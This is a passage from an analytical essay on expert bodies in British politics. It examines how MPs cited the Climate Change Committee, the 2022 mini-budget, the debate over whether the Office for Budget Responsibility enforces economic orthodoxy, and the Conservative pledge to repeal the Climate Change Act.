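A different reply puts the responsibility on ministers. If a minister says "the experts made me do it" about a decision that was hers, she is avoiding an argument, and the remedy is to press her for her own reasons. This fits Burnham's account, in which governments are the ones that depoliticise. British institutions may also make it difficult for ministers to shift blame this way. Patrick Diamond, who has studied New Labour's public service reforms, argues that depoliticisation in Britain operates within a Westminster model that requires centralised political control. A minister in such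 a system can hand over a task more easily than the blame for it, as the exchange-rate episode suggests. Even so, ministers can use expert advice to avoid an argument only if advisers have provided it, so advisers should care how ministers use their work.

The most interesting reply is that published advice gives the opposition something to argue with. Unlike the other two replies, it can be checked by counting.

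### What MPs and peers did with the CCC's advice

Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021), in *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates*, collected every mention of the CCC in the official record of parliamentary debates over nearly ten years. According to their earlier report, *The role of independent bodies in climate governance* (2018), MPs and peers mentioned the CCC or its sub-committee on adapting to climate change 856 times in 379 sittings between December 2008 and May 2018, 484 times in the Commons and 372 in the Lords. From 2010 to 2017, they referred to the CCC almost five times as often as to the IPCC.

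The researchers then closely read the six debates on carbon budgets in 2009, 2011 and 2016, the debates on the Energy Bill of 2015–16, and those on flooding between 2014 and 2016. They coded each reference for whether the speaker supported or criticised the CCC, whether the speaker used its evidence to support or criticise the government, and whether the speaker called for more or less action, if either. Two research assistants did the initial coding, and a principal investigator independently coded a sample as a check.

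Opposition politicians cited the CCC most often. Labour, which was in opposition for most of the period, made about 60% of the Commons mentions, and Conservative MPs made just under 25%. Shadow ministers cited the CCC more than ministers did, and no prime minister mentioned it. In the carbon budget debates, about two-thirds of the references that took a position on the government were critical of it, and in the flooding debates all of them were. Speakers in the flooding debates cited the sub-committee's figures on years of underinvestment in flood defences, and the government eventually agreed to spend more.

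Averchenkova and colleagues found little evidence that the CCC served as a "legitimiser" for choices the government had already made, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that advisers mainly give ministers cover. They describe it mainly as a "knowledge broker" that supplies information politicians trust, and at times as a "policy entrepreneur" that promotes its own policies.

But the debate that the CCC informed was almost entirely one-sided. In the carbon budget debates, every speaker who cited it while calling for action wanted more ambition. In the Energy Bill debates, all but two of the references to its evidence were made in support of more ambition. Criticism of the CCC also declined, from nine peers who criticised its analysis or recommendations in 2009 to two peers and the secretary of state in 2011 and nobody in 2016.

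Averchenkova and colleagues read the general support as a sign of trust. Swyngedouw would presumably read it as a sign that only one kind of argument was still respectable. Both readings fit the numbers. An MP who thought the government was moving too slowly could quote an official body with a staff of about 30, while an MP who thought it was moving too fast had no comparable body to quote. This is partly because the CCC's job is to advise on meeting a target that Parliament has set. But the CCC had recommended the original target, a cut of at least 80% by 2050, so Parliament was not solely responsible for framing the debate this way.

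The study cannot show whether MPs argued more or less about emissions before they had an official adviser, because its count begins in the month the CCC started work. It also leaves out select committee hearings, where MPs question experts at length. The coders grouped neutral references with supportive ones, which makes the CCC look better liked than it may have been. Lord Deben, the CCC's chairman, sat in the Lords and made 5.8% of all mentions himself. One of the researchers, Sam Fankhauser, had been a member of the CCC until 2016, which they disclosed.

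Any opposition might quote the CCC against the government, or Labour might simply care more about climate policy. The data cannot separate these explanations because Labour was in government for only the first year and a half, but a follow-up could. Averchenkova and Machani (2026), in *Democratic Innovations for Climate Transitions*, examine the CCC's influence from 2019 to 2025 using more than 1,700 parliamentary contributions, a period that includes Labour's return to office in July 2024. If the Conservatives then began quoting the CCC against ministers, the tactic works for any party out of power, but if they attacked the CCC instead, it mostly served one side.

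### Climate policy becomes contentious again

The parliamentary count stops in 2018, just before the agreement it describes began to break up. McDaniel, Leston Bandeira and Nisbett (2026), in *Political elite climate consensus erosion*, combined a computer analysis of 9,000 parliamentary contributions from 2017 to 2022 with 13 interviews of parliamentarians. They found that most of what politicians said still favoured climate action, but support varied a great deal between and within parties, and divisions among Conservatives made it more volatile and increasingly ambivalent.

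*Navigating the backlash*, a report for campaigners who want more ambitious climate policy, dates the change to 2021. Until then, Labour and the Conservatives had competed over who was doing better at cutting emissions, and afterwards they also competed over how ambitious the country should be. In Hay's terms, the goal had left the realm of necessity and become a political question again.

Asiamah, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Legally robust, politically fragile?*, studied 127 texts from the Conservatives' years in government between 2010 and 2024, including manifestos, prime ministers' speeches and parliamentary debates. The targets, carbon budgets and Climate Change Committee (CCC) all survived in law, but the case that ministers made for them weakened. The researchers found that ministers offered competing justifications, such as global leadership and low bills, or largely stopped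 talking about the commitments. Sometimes they "orphaned" a target by never connecting it to people's daily concerns. Some politicians also recast the whole system as a burden imposed by unaccountable elites, or "antagonistic reframing". The researchers derived these categories from the same texts they used them to describe, so the study is better as an account of what happened than as a test of why.

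Orphaning ought to worry supporters of the CCC. A minister who can rely on a statute and a committee may get out of the habit of explaining why the policy is worth its cost. Few politicians then have a ready answer when someone attacks it. That would be a form of depoliticisation, and the advisers would have contributed to it just by being reliable.

Elected politicians have also kept arguments about climate change out of sight for their own reasons, both by acting stealthily and by appealing to pragmatism. Westlake and Willis (2025), in *From stealth to pragmatism*, interviewed MPs about the years from 2018 to 2023. Over that period, climate change went from an outsiders' issue that politicians promoted "by stealth" to a mainstream one that most of them openly supported in general terms. MPs also talked more about "pragmatism". Some used the word to protect a fragile consensus, and some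 to defend fossil fuel companies or to dismiss calls for faster change as "extreme". The sample was small, with 15 MPs and a focus group (Lancaster University, *Lancaster research shows UK politicians shifting from ‘stealth’ to ‘pragmatism’*).

The broad consensus and the angry reaction against elites that followed fit Mouffe's prediction that suppressed conflict would return, but the mechanism she describes fits less well. In her account, voters break away because no party speaks for them, so we would expect the public to have split before the politicians did. One researcher interviewed for the BBC's *How the political consensus on climate change has shattered* says that the split has been "far more profound" among the elite than among the public. That looks more like politicians finding a new way to compete. The energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine also made costs a much easier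 subject to campaign on, and would have done so even without a committee.

Recent studies rule out the simple version of the charge, that an expert adviser takes an issue out of politics and keeps it out. The CCC had the same basic role in 2024 as in 2010, but the argument about climate policy had changed completely.

### How to recognise it

The quickest way to tell a depoliticised decision from one in which a minister took good advice is to look at how the minister defends it. A minister who says that the CCC recommended a carbon budget and explains why she thinks it is worth the cost has taken responsibility for the choice, while one who can only repeat that the CCC recommended it is using the adviser as cover. Researchers could code ministers' speeches for this difference as easily as they coded references to the CCC.

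The record of disagreement is harder to interpret. Ministers largely ignored the CCC's calls for more action on carbon capture, low-carbon heating and farm emissions. But their formal responses often promised only to "explore" or "consult on" a proposal, which avoided the argument by neither accepting nor rejecting the advice. A clear refusal with reasons is a healthier sign than a vague welcome. If a government never refuses advice, the advice may be excellent or ministers may be afraid to reject it. Only evidence of plans they dropped in private, from interviews or released papers, could show which explanation is right.

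It also matters whether an adviser's reports are useful to critics on both sides of the government's policy. Up to 2018, the CCC's work was useful mainly to people who wanted to cut emissions faster. Reports that costed a slower path as well as a faster one would also give evidence to people who wanted to go slower.

Whom voters blame for a failed policy can be evidence of depoliticisation. Burnham's theory implies that people blame ministers less when an independent body stands between ministers and the decision. An experiment could describe the same failed policy to two groups, tell only one that ministers had followed independent advice, and ask both who was at fault.

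Reading only the debates held after the adviser arrived will not reveal an argument that people have stopped having. A proper test would compare what MPs said about emissions in the years before and after December 2008, and look for questions they had stopped asking. It would also need to include a similar country with no such committee, because MPs drop subjects for many reasons.

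## The charge of orthodoxy against the Office for Budget Responsibility

Critics of the OBR usually accuse it of enforcing an orthodoxy, meaning a set of expert assumptions that officials treat as fact although informed people dispute them. They rarely accuse it of favouring a party. Liz Truss made the word "orthodoxy" famous when she campaigned for the Conservative leadership in the summer of 2022. She blamed "Treasury orthodoxy" for about twenty years of weak growth, and promised to cut taxes immediately rather than wait for the public finances to improve. As prime minister she did so without an OBR forecast, and the results have influenced arguments about the OBR ever since.

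### The mini-budget of 2022

Truss took office on 6 September 2022. Within days her chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, dismissed the Treasury's most senior official, Sir Tom Scholar. The OBR sent Kwarteng a draft forecast on his first day and offered to update it in time for his first big announcement, but he did not accept.

On 23 September he announced tax cuts that would cost about £45 billion a year by 2026–27. They included cancelling a planned rise in corporation tax and abolishing the top rate of income tax. The government had just promised to hold down energy bills, at an expected cost of £60 billion over six months. The "mini-budget", as it became known, came with no official forecast of how these measures would affect borrowing and debt.

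The government borrows by selling bonds known as gilts. When investors sell their gilts, the price falls and the yield rises. The yield is the return a new buyer gets, so it is roughly the rate at which the government can borrow. The yield on 30-year gilts rose from about 3.8% just before the mini-budget to about 5% on 28 September, a very large move for that market in less than a week. The pound briefly fell to a record low against the dollar.

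Pension funds made the fall in gilt prices worse. Many had bought gilts partly with borrowed money, to match pensions they would owe decades later. If a fund held £100 million of gilts, half of them bought with borrowed money, a 20% fall in prices would leave it with £80 million of gilts and £50 million of debt, so only £30 million would be its own. To get back to borrowing no more than it owned, it would have to find new cash quickly or sell £20 million of gilts. In September 2022 many funds were selling at once, which pushed prices down further and forced them to sell more.

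On 28 September the Bank of England offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts a day for 13 working days, a maximum of £65 billion. Yields on 30-year gilts fell by about a percentage point that day. The Bank had bought £19.3 billion of gilts when the scheme closed on 14 October.

On 3 October Kwarteng dropped the plan to abolish the top rate of income tax. Truss sacked him on 14 October and restored the planned rise in corporation tax, and three days later his successor, Jeremy Hunt, scrapped most of the remaining tax cuts. Together the reversals were worth about £32 billion a year. Truss announced her resignation on 20 October. Hunt presented his own plans on 17 November, with a full OBR forecast.

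### What the episode can prove

Truss has since blamed the Treasury, the OBR and the Bank for her fall. She says nobody warned her about the pension funds. Her supporters add that the Bank had unsettled investors the day before the mini-budget by announcing that it would start selling some of its gilts.

Truss has a point about the pension funds. Researchers at the Bank later estimated that the funds' forced sales accounted for at least half of the fall in gilt prices. Regulators had allowed that weakness to build up, and a prime minister could reasonably expect to be warned about it. But the funds had to sell because gilt prices were already falling, so their sales enlarged a shock that had begun elsewhere. The estimate measures how much of the damage came from those sales, and is little guide to whether investors were right to dislike the mini-budget. An OBR forecast would not have given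 Truss that warning either, because the OBR does not supervise pension funds.

Supporters of the OBR claim too much as well. Rentoul, in *Scrapping the OBR could be Nigel Farage’s Liz Truss moment*, calls the mini-budget "a real-world experiment" in governing without the OBR. It was a poor experiment because interest rates were also rising around the world, the government was about to borrow heavily for energy bills, and the chancellor had just sacked his top official. Nobody can separate the effect of the missing forecast from that of the tax cuts. An OBR forecast might have calmed investors by replacing rumours with a number. It might equally have shown debt rising without end and frightened them more, or persuaded Kwarteng to announce something smaller.

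The episode shows that a chancellor who bypasses the OBR can still be constrained. Rentoul describes an exchange at King's College London in which Kwarteng said that the OBR was "probably too powerful" and held back radical governments. Ed Balls, a former Labour minister who now teaches there, replied that Kwarteng had cut the OBR out and had still been constrained. The constraint was investors' willingness to lend, and voters who wanted the tax cuts lost them without any intervention by the OBR.

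The mini-budget also made the OBR harder for Truss's successors to defy, although she had set out to weaken the orthodoxy. John Glen, a Conservative MP who later served as a Treasury minister, argued in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 17 March that because of 2022 the OBR is now "essentially a sovereign arbiter" of short-term decisions. Ben Clift, a political economist at the University of Warwick who has written a book about the OBR, said in similar evidence that when borrowing was cheap, a chancellor could have explained why she disagreed with the OBR and carried on, and that this was probably how the system was meant to work. He does not think a chancellor could do so now.

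The new Labour government introduced the fiscal lock in 2024 in response to the mini-budget. The mini-budget's tax cuts, at £45 billion a year, were well over the lock's threshold of 1% of GDP, so today the OBR would have to publish a forecast or costing of them. The energy scheme might be exempt as a temporary emergency measure. Curtice told the Treasury Committee that the principle was good because it matters that governments announce large measures alongside a forecast.

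### The charge crosses the parties

Labour MPs soon made the complaint themselves. In March 2025 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced further welfare cuts after an unfavourable OBR forecast, and some Labour MPs took this as proof that the OBR had too much power. The Trades Union Congress called it a "straitjacket" on growth (Eaton, 2026, *Don't abolish the OBR*). Louise Haigh, a former transport secretary on the left of the party, listed it among the "unelected institutions" that limit what governments attempt. By September 2025 she was accusing the government of "excessive deference" (City AM, *Louise Haigh doubles down on demand for OBR overhaul*).

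The OBR then accidentally damaged its own reputation on 26 November 2025, when outsiders opened its forecast online about 45 minutes before Reeves delivered her Budget. Richard Hughes, the chair, resigned on 1 December. He later called it "a technical but serious error" in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 25 February, and took full personal responsibility. The leak had nothing to do with economic assumptions, but the Treasury Committee responded by opening an inquiry into the OBR's whole role, and its opponents had a new opportunity to criticise it.

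In January 2026, Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, said he was giving "very serious thought" to whether the country would be better off without the OBR, which he called "a Blairite-style quango" that was dictating to elected politicians. Henrys, in *Reform thinking about scrapping 'unhelpful' Budget watchdog if elected, Farage says*, reports that he would not say who would produce the forecasts instead. "The ultimate forecaster is called the bond market," he added. This fits poorly with his complaint about the OBR, because voters cannot remove bond investors either.

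The Conservatives saw an opportunity to distance themselves from both Farage and Truss. Their shadow chancellor, Mel Stride, promised to keep the OBR, although he thought it could model the effects of taxes better. City AM's *Stride vows to protect OBR in new dividing line with Farage* reported that party officials believed abolition would raise the government's borrowing costs.

Reform changed its position within weeks. Robert Jenrick, who had left the Conservatives in January and become Reform's Treasury spokesman, said on 18 February that the party would reform the OBR rather than abolish it. According to The Independent's *Reform UK to overhaul OBR if it gets into power*, he would break up a "cosy consensus", recruit people with more varied opinions, and hold competitions for "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. He also said the OBR had overestimated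 the benefits of low-skilled migration. This criticism is more useful than Farage's because it concerns an assumption that economists can check.

Two parliamentary committees defended the OBR. In April 2026 the Lords Economic Affairs Committee published a report on the OBR. Its chair, the Labour peer Lord Wood, called the criticisms "misguided", according to City AM's *Labour peer tells Reeves not to use headroom as ‘piggy bank’*, and the committee asked chancellors to leave larger margins. In September the Treasury Committee's *Don’t shoot the messenger* (2026) rejected any fundamental change to the OBR's position or independence. It found that demands for reform often come from people who want to spend more. That may be true of some critics, but they can still be right that a forecaster's assumption is wrong.

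The Treasury Committee's inquiry page, *The OBR*, listed no government reply at the start of October. Governments normally reply to select committee reports within two months, so this reply would be due by late November.

By then a new government was in place to answer the charge. Andy Burnham had become prime minister in July, with John Healey as chancellor, and Healey followed the procedure that Kwarteng had skipped. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) records that the OBR gave Healey an assessment on 20 July, and that he then gave it more than the required ten weeks' notice of his Budget on 28 October. Two days after the Budget, Jenrick's *The OBR is clear* (2026) cited the OBR to support his claim that none of the Budget's measures would raise growth. Opposition politicians had likewise cited the Climate Change Committee when criticising the government.

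### How a forecast becomes a cut

The practical complaint behind all this is that a small change in an uncertain forecast can cost people their benefits. Julian Jessop, an economist at the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, explained to the Treasury Committee how uncertain the forecast is. Borrowing is the gap between two very large numbers. Suppose the government spends £1.5 trillion a year and raises £1.5 trillion in tax. If spending turns out 1% higher than forecast and tax 1% lower, each error is £15 billion and together they add £30 billion to borrowing. (If both turn out 1% higher, they cancel out.)

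In spring 2025 the chancellor had £9.9 billion of headroom against her main rule, about two-thirds of 1% of Jessop's £1.5 trillion. An error of that size in either spending or tax would have removed it. The OBR put the chance that she would meet the rule at only 54%.

Reeves had set the rule herself. In October 2024 the OBR forecast a current budget surplus of £9.9 billion for 2029–30, the target year for her rule. By March 2025 it expected a deficit of £4.1 billion before any new measures, largely because the government's borrowing costs had risen. Reeves had called her rules non-negotiable, so she cut planned spending, including £4.8 billion from welfare. She added some of the welfare cuts late, after the OBR judged that her first set of reforms would save less than ministers had claimed. The final forecast again showed a surplus of £9.9 billion.

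The rule required only £4.1 billion of this. The other £9.9 billion restored a margin that Reeves had chosen, and she could have chosen a smaller one, raised taxes or asked the Commons for a different rule. Eaton defends the OBR in much the same way, arguing that Reeves was free to do something else, whatever one thinks of the welfare cuts.

Events in the summer of 2025 are evidence against the view that the OBR has a veto. Labour backbenchers threatened to vote down cuts to disability benefits, and the government removed the cuts from its bill. The OBR could not stop this, although its next forecast had to include the lost savings.

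| Forecast | Headroom against the main rule in 2029–30 |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | £9.9 billion |
| March 2025, before new measures | –£4.1 billion |
| March 2025, after new measures | £9.9 billion |
| November 2025 | £22 billion |
| March 2026 | £23.6 billion |
| October 2026 | £15 billion |

The last two rows show how a chancellor can respond when the margin is larger. War in the Middle East pushed up interest rates in 2026, and HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports the OBR's estimate that this added an average of £14 billion a year to debt interest. Healey let the headroom shrink rather than offsetting the loss with cuts. Investment Week's *Budget 26* (2026) quotes him as saying, "That is what a buffer is for." He did raise some taxes, and Hindustan Times' *Britain’s defensive budget did little to tackle deeper problems* points out that without them the margin would have fallen further.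 But a large adverse revision did not lead to a rush for savings like the one in 2025. The OBR had the same powers on both occasions. The outcomes differed because Reeves had rebuilt the margin in November 2025 and Healey was willing to use it.

### The judgements inside the forecast

The size of the margin explains why revisions matter so much, but it does not settle whether the OBR's assumptions are an orthodoxy. The Treasury Committee put that question to Clift, Jessop and two other economists, Lydia Prieg and Ruth Curtice. Prieg is chief economist of the New Economics Foundation, a think tank on the left. Curtice runs the Resolution Foundation, which studies living standards, and used to negotiate the OBR's budget for the Treasury.

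All four thought the OBR did its job reasonably well, and none accused it of bad faith. They disagreed about the implications of its having to use judgement. Prieg's argument is the most general. Economists publish a range of estimates for almost everything, so a forecaster has to choose among them, and she regards each choice as a value judgement. That includes the seemingly neutral choice to stay near the middle of the published research, which makes it harder for a government to get credit for trying anything unusual.

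Prieg uses the term too broadly. Whether a reform will raise output by 0.1% or 0.3% is a question of fact, even if nobody knows the answer yet. Values matter when the evidence is inconclusive and someone must decide which mistake would be worse. But her point about the middle of the research helps to explain why Truss and the TUC could both complain about the OBR. Truss wanted credit for tax cuts and the TUC wanted it for public investment, and a cautious default works against both.

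#### Productivity

The most important assumption is how fast output per worker will grow. Faster growth raises wages and profits, and therefore tax receipts, and the effect builds up every year until the target year. In November 2025 the OBR cut its growth assumption to 1.0% a year, which it estimated would by itself reduce tax receipts by about £16 billion in 2029–30. That was more than all of Reeves's headroom in spring 2025.

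Clift told the Treasury Committee that the OBR had kept assuming that Britain would return to something like its growth before the financial crisis of 2008, and had kept having to revise its forecasts down. Political economists and economic geographers, he said, had stopped believing in that return. Mainstream forecasters go on treating the past as a guide to the future. This is the best example of an orthodoxy in the whole dispute, since informed people outside the profession disputed the assumption for years and seem to have been right. (Clift exaggerates how far the OBR clung to it. Productivity grew by about 2% a year before the crisis, so by 2025 the OBR had already given up much of the hoped-for recovery.)

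This is an odd example for the OBR's critics to use, though, because an optimistic productivity forecast makes future tax receipts look larger and gives the chancellor more room to spend or cut taxes. If the OBR had listened to Clift's geographers in 2012, chancellors would have faced tighter limits.

One person is often responsible for this judgement, because the three members of the OBR's leading committee divide the work and the member who covers the economy leads on growth. Clift said that this person's training and gut feelings significantly drive the assumptions, so the forecast may change when someone else takes the post. He also observed that every member in 15 years had been a white man. An equally competent economist with different instincts might have produced a different number, which is a sign that the policy depends on expert judgement as well as the facts.

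#### Multipliers

A fiscal multiplier is the amount by which national output changes when the government changes spending or tax by £1. In its first forecasts in 2010, the OBR used a multiplier of 0.6 for day-to-day public spending and 1 for investment. If a chancellor cuts day-to-day spending by £10 billion, output falls by £6 billion with a multiplier of 0.6. If the government loses 40p in lower taxes and higher benefits for each pound of lost output, it loses £2.4 billion, and borrowing falls by £7.6 billion. With a multiplier of 1.2, output falls by £12 billion, the government loses £4.8 billion, and borrowing falls by only £5.2 billion. A forecaster who uses the lower multiplier therefore makes the cut look less harmful to output and more effective at reducing borrowing.

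The OBR also assumes that these effects fade within about five years, as the economy returns to the level that its workers and equipment can sustain, so they hardly affect a target year several years away. Most mainstream economists would accept this assumption, but people who think that a long slump does permanent damage would not. Clift gave multipliers as an example of a subject on which economists' views depend on their training. Jessop described the suspected bias as a belief in markets and a focus on supply rather than on managing demand. He admitted that it did not trouble him, as a former Treasury official who had worked for a pro-market think tank.

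#### Scoring reforms

If a reform makes people work or invest more, the economy grows and the extra tax revenue offsets some of the reform's cost. Counting this effect in the forecast is called dynamic scoring. According to Glen, the OBR now does it only for measures it expects to change output by at least 0.1% within five years.

As Prieg accepted, the OBR needs some threshold because nobody can model everything. But critics on the left and right each think it excludes the wrong things. Jessop worries that many tax rises on wealth, each too small to count, might together discourage people from starting businesses. Prieg worries about preventive spending, such as health programmes that save money decades later. The OBR does detailed work on traditional supply-side reforms but, she said, much less on preventive spending.

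Ministers respond to the threshold before the OBR has scored anything. Glen recalled a "cat and mouse" relationship when Hunt wanted credit for expanding childcare. Clift thinks some plans never leave the Treasury because officials expect the OBR to react badly. If so, the OBR influences policy in a way that voters cannot see and the published forecasts do not record. However, Clift gave no examples, and some of the abandoned plans may have been bad.

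Luke Murphy, a Labour MP on the committee, argued that if the OBR had been ignoring the benefits of good policies, those policies should by now have produced more growth than it forecast. Growth has in fact been lower. Prieg replied that Britain had invested too little for most of the past 20 years for such benefits to appear. She may be right, but her reply provides no evidence that the OBR ignores those benefits. Low growth does not disprove the claim either, since a reform could have had real benefits while other things held growth back. Settling the matter would require comparing the effects of individual reforms with what the OBR assumed.

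#### The horizon

The OBR forecasts five years ahead, so it gives a chancellor no credit for a benefit that arrives in year eight. City AM reported Haigh's view that this discourages public service reforms that take longer to produce benefits, and "risks entrenching decline". But Parliament and the Treasury set the five-year horizon, and the chancellor chooses the year in which her fiscal rule applies. A minister who believes in a slow reform can also fund it until the benefits arrive.

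A different problem is that the later years of the forecast contain spending plans that few people believe. Glen said in March that unprotected departments, those without a government promise to shield their budgets, faced real-terms cuts of 4.4% on paper, and that he could not imagine a Labour government making them. Hughes told the Treasury Committee that the OBR now has an explicit legal right to replace departmental plans with a more realistic estimate. Curtice was wary of the OBR using this right too freely. If the OBR decides that a party will not make the cuts it has promised, it is making a political prediction, and a party that did intend to make them would have good reason to object.

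### How much of the charge survives

The OBR's forecasts contain contestable judgements, and some have changed how much money chancellors had available. But the evidence does not support the idea that those judgements have deprived elected governments of money. Hughes said that the OBR had been more accurate and less biased than the Treasury used to be over the first three years of a forecast. In the fourth and fifth years it did worse, because it overestimated productivity and because departments spent more than planned. Both errors made the public finances look healthier than they turned out to be.

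Chote attributed the OBR's underestimates of borrowing partly to the design of its forecasts. The OBR must forecast what will happen under current policy, so when ministers later decide to spend more, borrowing exceeds the forecast even if the forecasters made no mistake.

Jessop's complaint about reforms can still be right, because a forecaster may be too pessimistic about what one policy would achieve and too optimistic about the economy as a whole. Curtice answered that the cure should match the diagnosis. If the forecasts have been too optimistic on average, and debt is high, reforms that give chancellors more freedom will make the larger problem worse. Clift would correct the productivity assumption first and then review how the OBR treats individual reforms, which seems the right order.

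The OBR publishes a range of possible outcomes around its central forecast, and Clift praised its honesty about how wide that range is. He blamed the media for picking out a single number. But the chancellor's rule also depends on that number, since a surplus of £1 passes and a deficit of £1 fails. Because everyone focuses on whether the rule is met, the OBR's warnings about uncertainty have little effect.

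Defenders place most of the responsibility on politicians. Chote told the Treasury Committee that he was wary of anyone who says the OBR "forced" a decision, because ministers set the targets and choose how to respond. He said that 42 of about 55 fiscal watchdogs around the world recommend policies, but the OBR does not. Dame Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, made a similar point in its September announcement, saying that forecasts matter more when chancellors choose to leave "razor-thin margins".

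The defence is sound as far as it goes, but it relies on the chancellor being free to disagree with the OBR, and Glen and Clift think that freedom has nearly disappeared. The Treasury under Jim Callaghan or Nigel Lawson could dispute an outside forecast and publish its own. A chancellor who disagrees with the OBR today has a legal right to explain why, but also good reason to fear how gilt investors will react. Curtice said that any constraint worth having will sometimes hurt, and that the question is whether we want one. Voters and Parliament should decide that, but not how fast productivity will grow. The trouble comes when one unelected person's productivity forecast determines how much the constraint hurts.

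### Proposals for reform

The mildest proposal is to add members. Curtice told the Treasury Committee that five members would be a significant improvement on three, and that similar committees abroad have six on average. Appointments could then overlap, and no single economist would have so much influence over the growth forecast. Clift would add an advisory board of economists from different schools to challenge the assumptions. Neither change would weaken the constraint on chancellors or cost much. But five people with the same training could share the same blind spot, so their backgrounds matter more than their number. Jenrick's superforecasters might help with accuracy over a year or two, but they would help less with productivity five years ahead, because it takes too long to find out who was right.

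Prieg wants a committee of perhaps nine members who could each dissent in public, as members of Germany's Council of Economic Experts may. A chancellor whose plan had the support of three members could cite them and go ahead, but one with no support would find it much harder. This would deal directly with hidden judgements, because voters could see where experts differed. But a chancellor would need only one sympathetic member to claim expert backing, and would have a strong reason to appoint one, so the Treasury Committee's veto over appointments would become much more important.

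Prieg, from a think tank on the left, and Jessop, from a free-market one, both want to return the official forecast to the Treasury and leave an independent body to check it. Jessop would have that body intervene only over a "clear and obvious error". An elected minister would then be responsible for the disputed assumptions, which answers the democratic complaint better than any other proposal. But it would also bring back the temptation for ministers to skew the forecast, which led to the OBR's creation. Curtice opposed the change for that reason, and Chote added a practical objection. When he was chair, the equivalent of about 125 full-time officials in other departments supplied material for the OBR's forecast. Watchdogs that only check a government's forecast tend to have more trouble getting information, so the public might lose its means of checking the minister's assumptions.

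The ten-year forecast has the widest support, from Haigh on the Labour left to the Treasury Committee. Clift was doubtful because nobody can hold a government to plans for a decade ahead. The committee admits the uncertainty and recommends that the longer forecast have no bearing on the fiscal rules. That is prudent, but it removes most of what Haigh hoped to gain, because a chancellor short of money in 2029–30 would still be short even if the separate longer forecast showed benefits in 2035.

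Other proposals would change the rules instead. The Institute for Fiscal Studies suggested replacing a single pass-or-fail test with a set of "traffic lights" covering several measures of fiscal health. Jessop liked this as a way of presenting the figures but feared that ministers would point to whichever light was green. Hughes said in City AM's *Made to be broken?* that British fiscal rules last less than two years on average and that he would like to see some of them met.

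Jessop made a smaller suggestion that deserves more attention than it has received. He asked the OBR to publish standard alternatives to its central forecast, such as one with growth a quarter of a point higher and another with spending 1% or 2% higher. A confident chancellor could then say openly that she was relying on the higher-growth forecast, and voters could judge her on it. These would be conditional forecasts, which Richard Jeffrey's successors recommend when the evidence does not support a probability.

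Curtice's suggestion concerns the OBR's choice of target, which is a central forecast, one as likely to be too high as too low. Bad surprises for the public finances tend to be larger than good ones, so Parliament might prefer to plan on a slightly cautious forecast. Parliament could openly decide how cautious to be, a value judgement that weighs the harm of unnecessary cuts today against the harm of higher debt later. She raised a similar choice about interest rates. The OBR bases its debt-interest forecast on market prices over about ten days, which keeps it up to date but means that one bad fortnight can remove billions from the headroom. A three-month average would be steadier but less current. The OBR still used ten working days for the economy forecast it completed on 8 September 2026, before it added the Budget measures.

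## The pledges to repeal the Climate Change Act and abolish its Committee

Labour, the Conservatives and Reform UK all now intend to keep the OBR in some form, but in October 2025 the Conservatives promised to abolish the CCC and repeal the Climate Change Act 2008. Conservative MPs had voted for the Act by 131 to five.

### The party that wanted a stronger committee

The Act grew out of a climate bill that Friends of the Earth campaigners Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams drafted in early 2005, based on five-year limits on emissions. Tony Blair's government did not want a new law, but backbenchers from the three main parties introduced the bill in Parliament that July, and 412 MPs eventually backed the campaign.

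David Cameron, who became Conservative leader in December 2005, published his own draft climate bill in September 2006, partly to improve his party's image. According to Carbon Brief, he pressed Blair in the Commons the next month for annual targets and "an independent body that can measure and adjust them". Such a body would have had delegated power over the targets, like the Bank of England's power over interest rates.

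In November 2006 Labour agreed to legislate but left the power to set targets with ministers and Parliament. Rachel Solomon Williams runs the Aldersgate Group, an alliance of businesses and other organisations that supports climate action. She says that MPs and peers "closely debated" whether the committee should have executive powers or only advise.

Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government, a think tank, believes Cameron's enthusiasm was why David Miliband, then environment secretary, could persuade a sceptical Gordon Brown at the Treasury to accept legally binding targets. The consensus of 2008 therefore arose partly because neither party wanted to look less green than the other. If Cameron had won the argument about the committee and its powers, today's Conservatives would have a much better case against the committee.

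### How the consensus ended

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, made the first serious complaint about the system in September 2023. He said that Parliament had barely examined earlier carbon budgets, and that MPs should consider the plans for meeting a budget when they voted on its size. He relaxed some climate policies in the same speech but did not change the 2050 target, the Act or the CCC.

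Kemi Badenoch, his successor as party leader, went much further on 2 October 2025 by pledging to repeal the Act. The Conservative Party's briefing on her announcement, *Repeal the Climate Change Act*, calls net zero by 2050 "impossible without bankrupting Britain" and promises to replace the Act with an energy strategy that puts cheap energy first. Ministers can rewrite a strategy, unlike an Act, without asking Parliament.

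Some of the politicians now attacking the Act had recently praised it. Claire Coutinho, the party's energy spokeswoman when Badenoch made the pledge, had written about 18 months earlier, as energy secretary, of her government's "unwavering commitment" to its emissions targets. Parallel Parliament's *Energy* (2025) records a Labour MP reading from the website of Andrew Bowie, another Conservative energy spokesman, where Bowie said he was proud of the "landmark" Act. Asked whether he now wanted to scrap it, Bowie said yes. The reversal looks opportunistic, but it also gave voters a choice between the main parties that they had not had for 17 years.

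Reform UK promises to "ditch net-zero", a pledge that covers the goal but not the future of the Climate Change Committee (CCC). The CCC would have much less to do if a government dropped the goal, though ministers might still want its advice on floods and heatwaves, which is also part of its job.

Parliament's vote on the seventh carbon budget in June 2026 showed the new division. Ed Miliband, the energy secretary, proposed a cap of 535 million tonnes of greenhouse gases for 2038 to 2042, an average of 107 million tonnes a year (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The CCC had recommended the same cap. The table compares the Commons votes on the Act in 2008 and on this budget, using figures from Carbon Brief and TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026).

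| Party | For the Act, October 2008 | Against | For the seventh carbon budget, June 2026 | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 263 | 0 | 264 | 0 |
| Conservative | 131 | 5 | 0 | 85 |
| Liberal Democrat | 52 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Reform UK | – | – | 0 | 6 |
| Others | 19 | 0 | 15 | 2 |
| Total | 465 | 5 | 329 | 93 |

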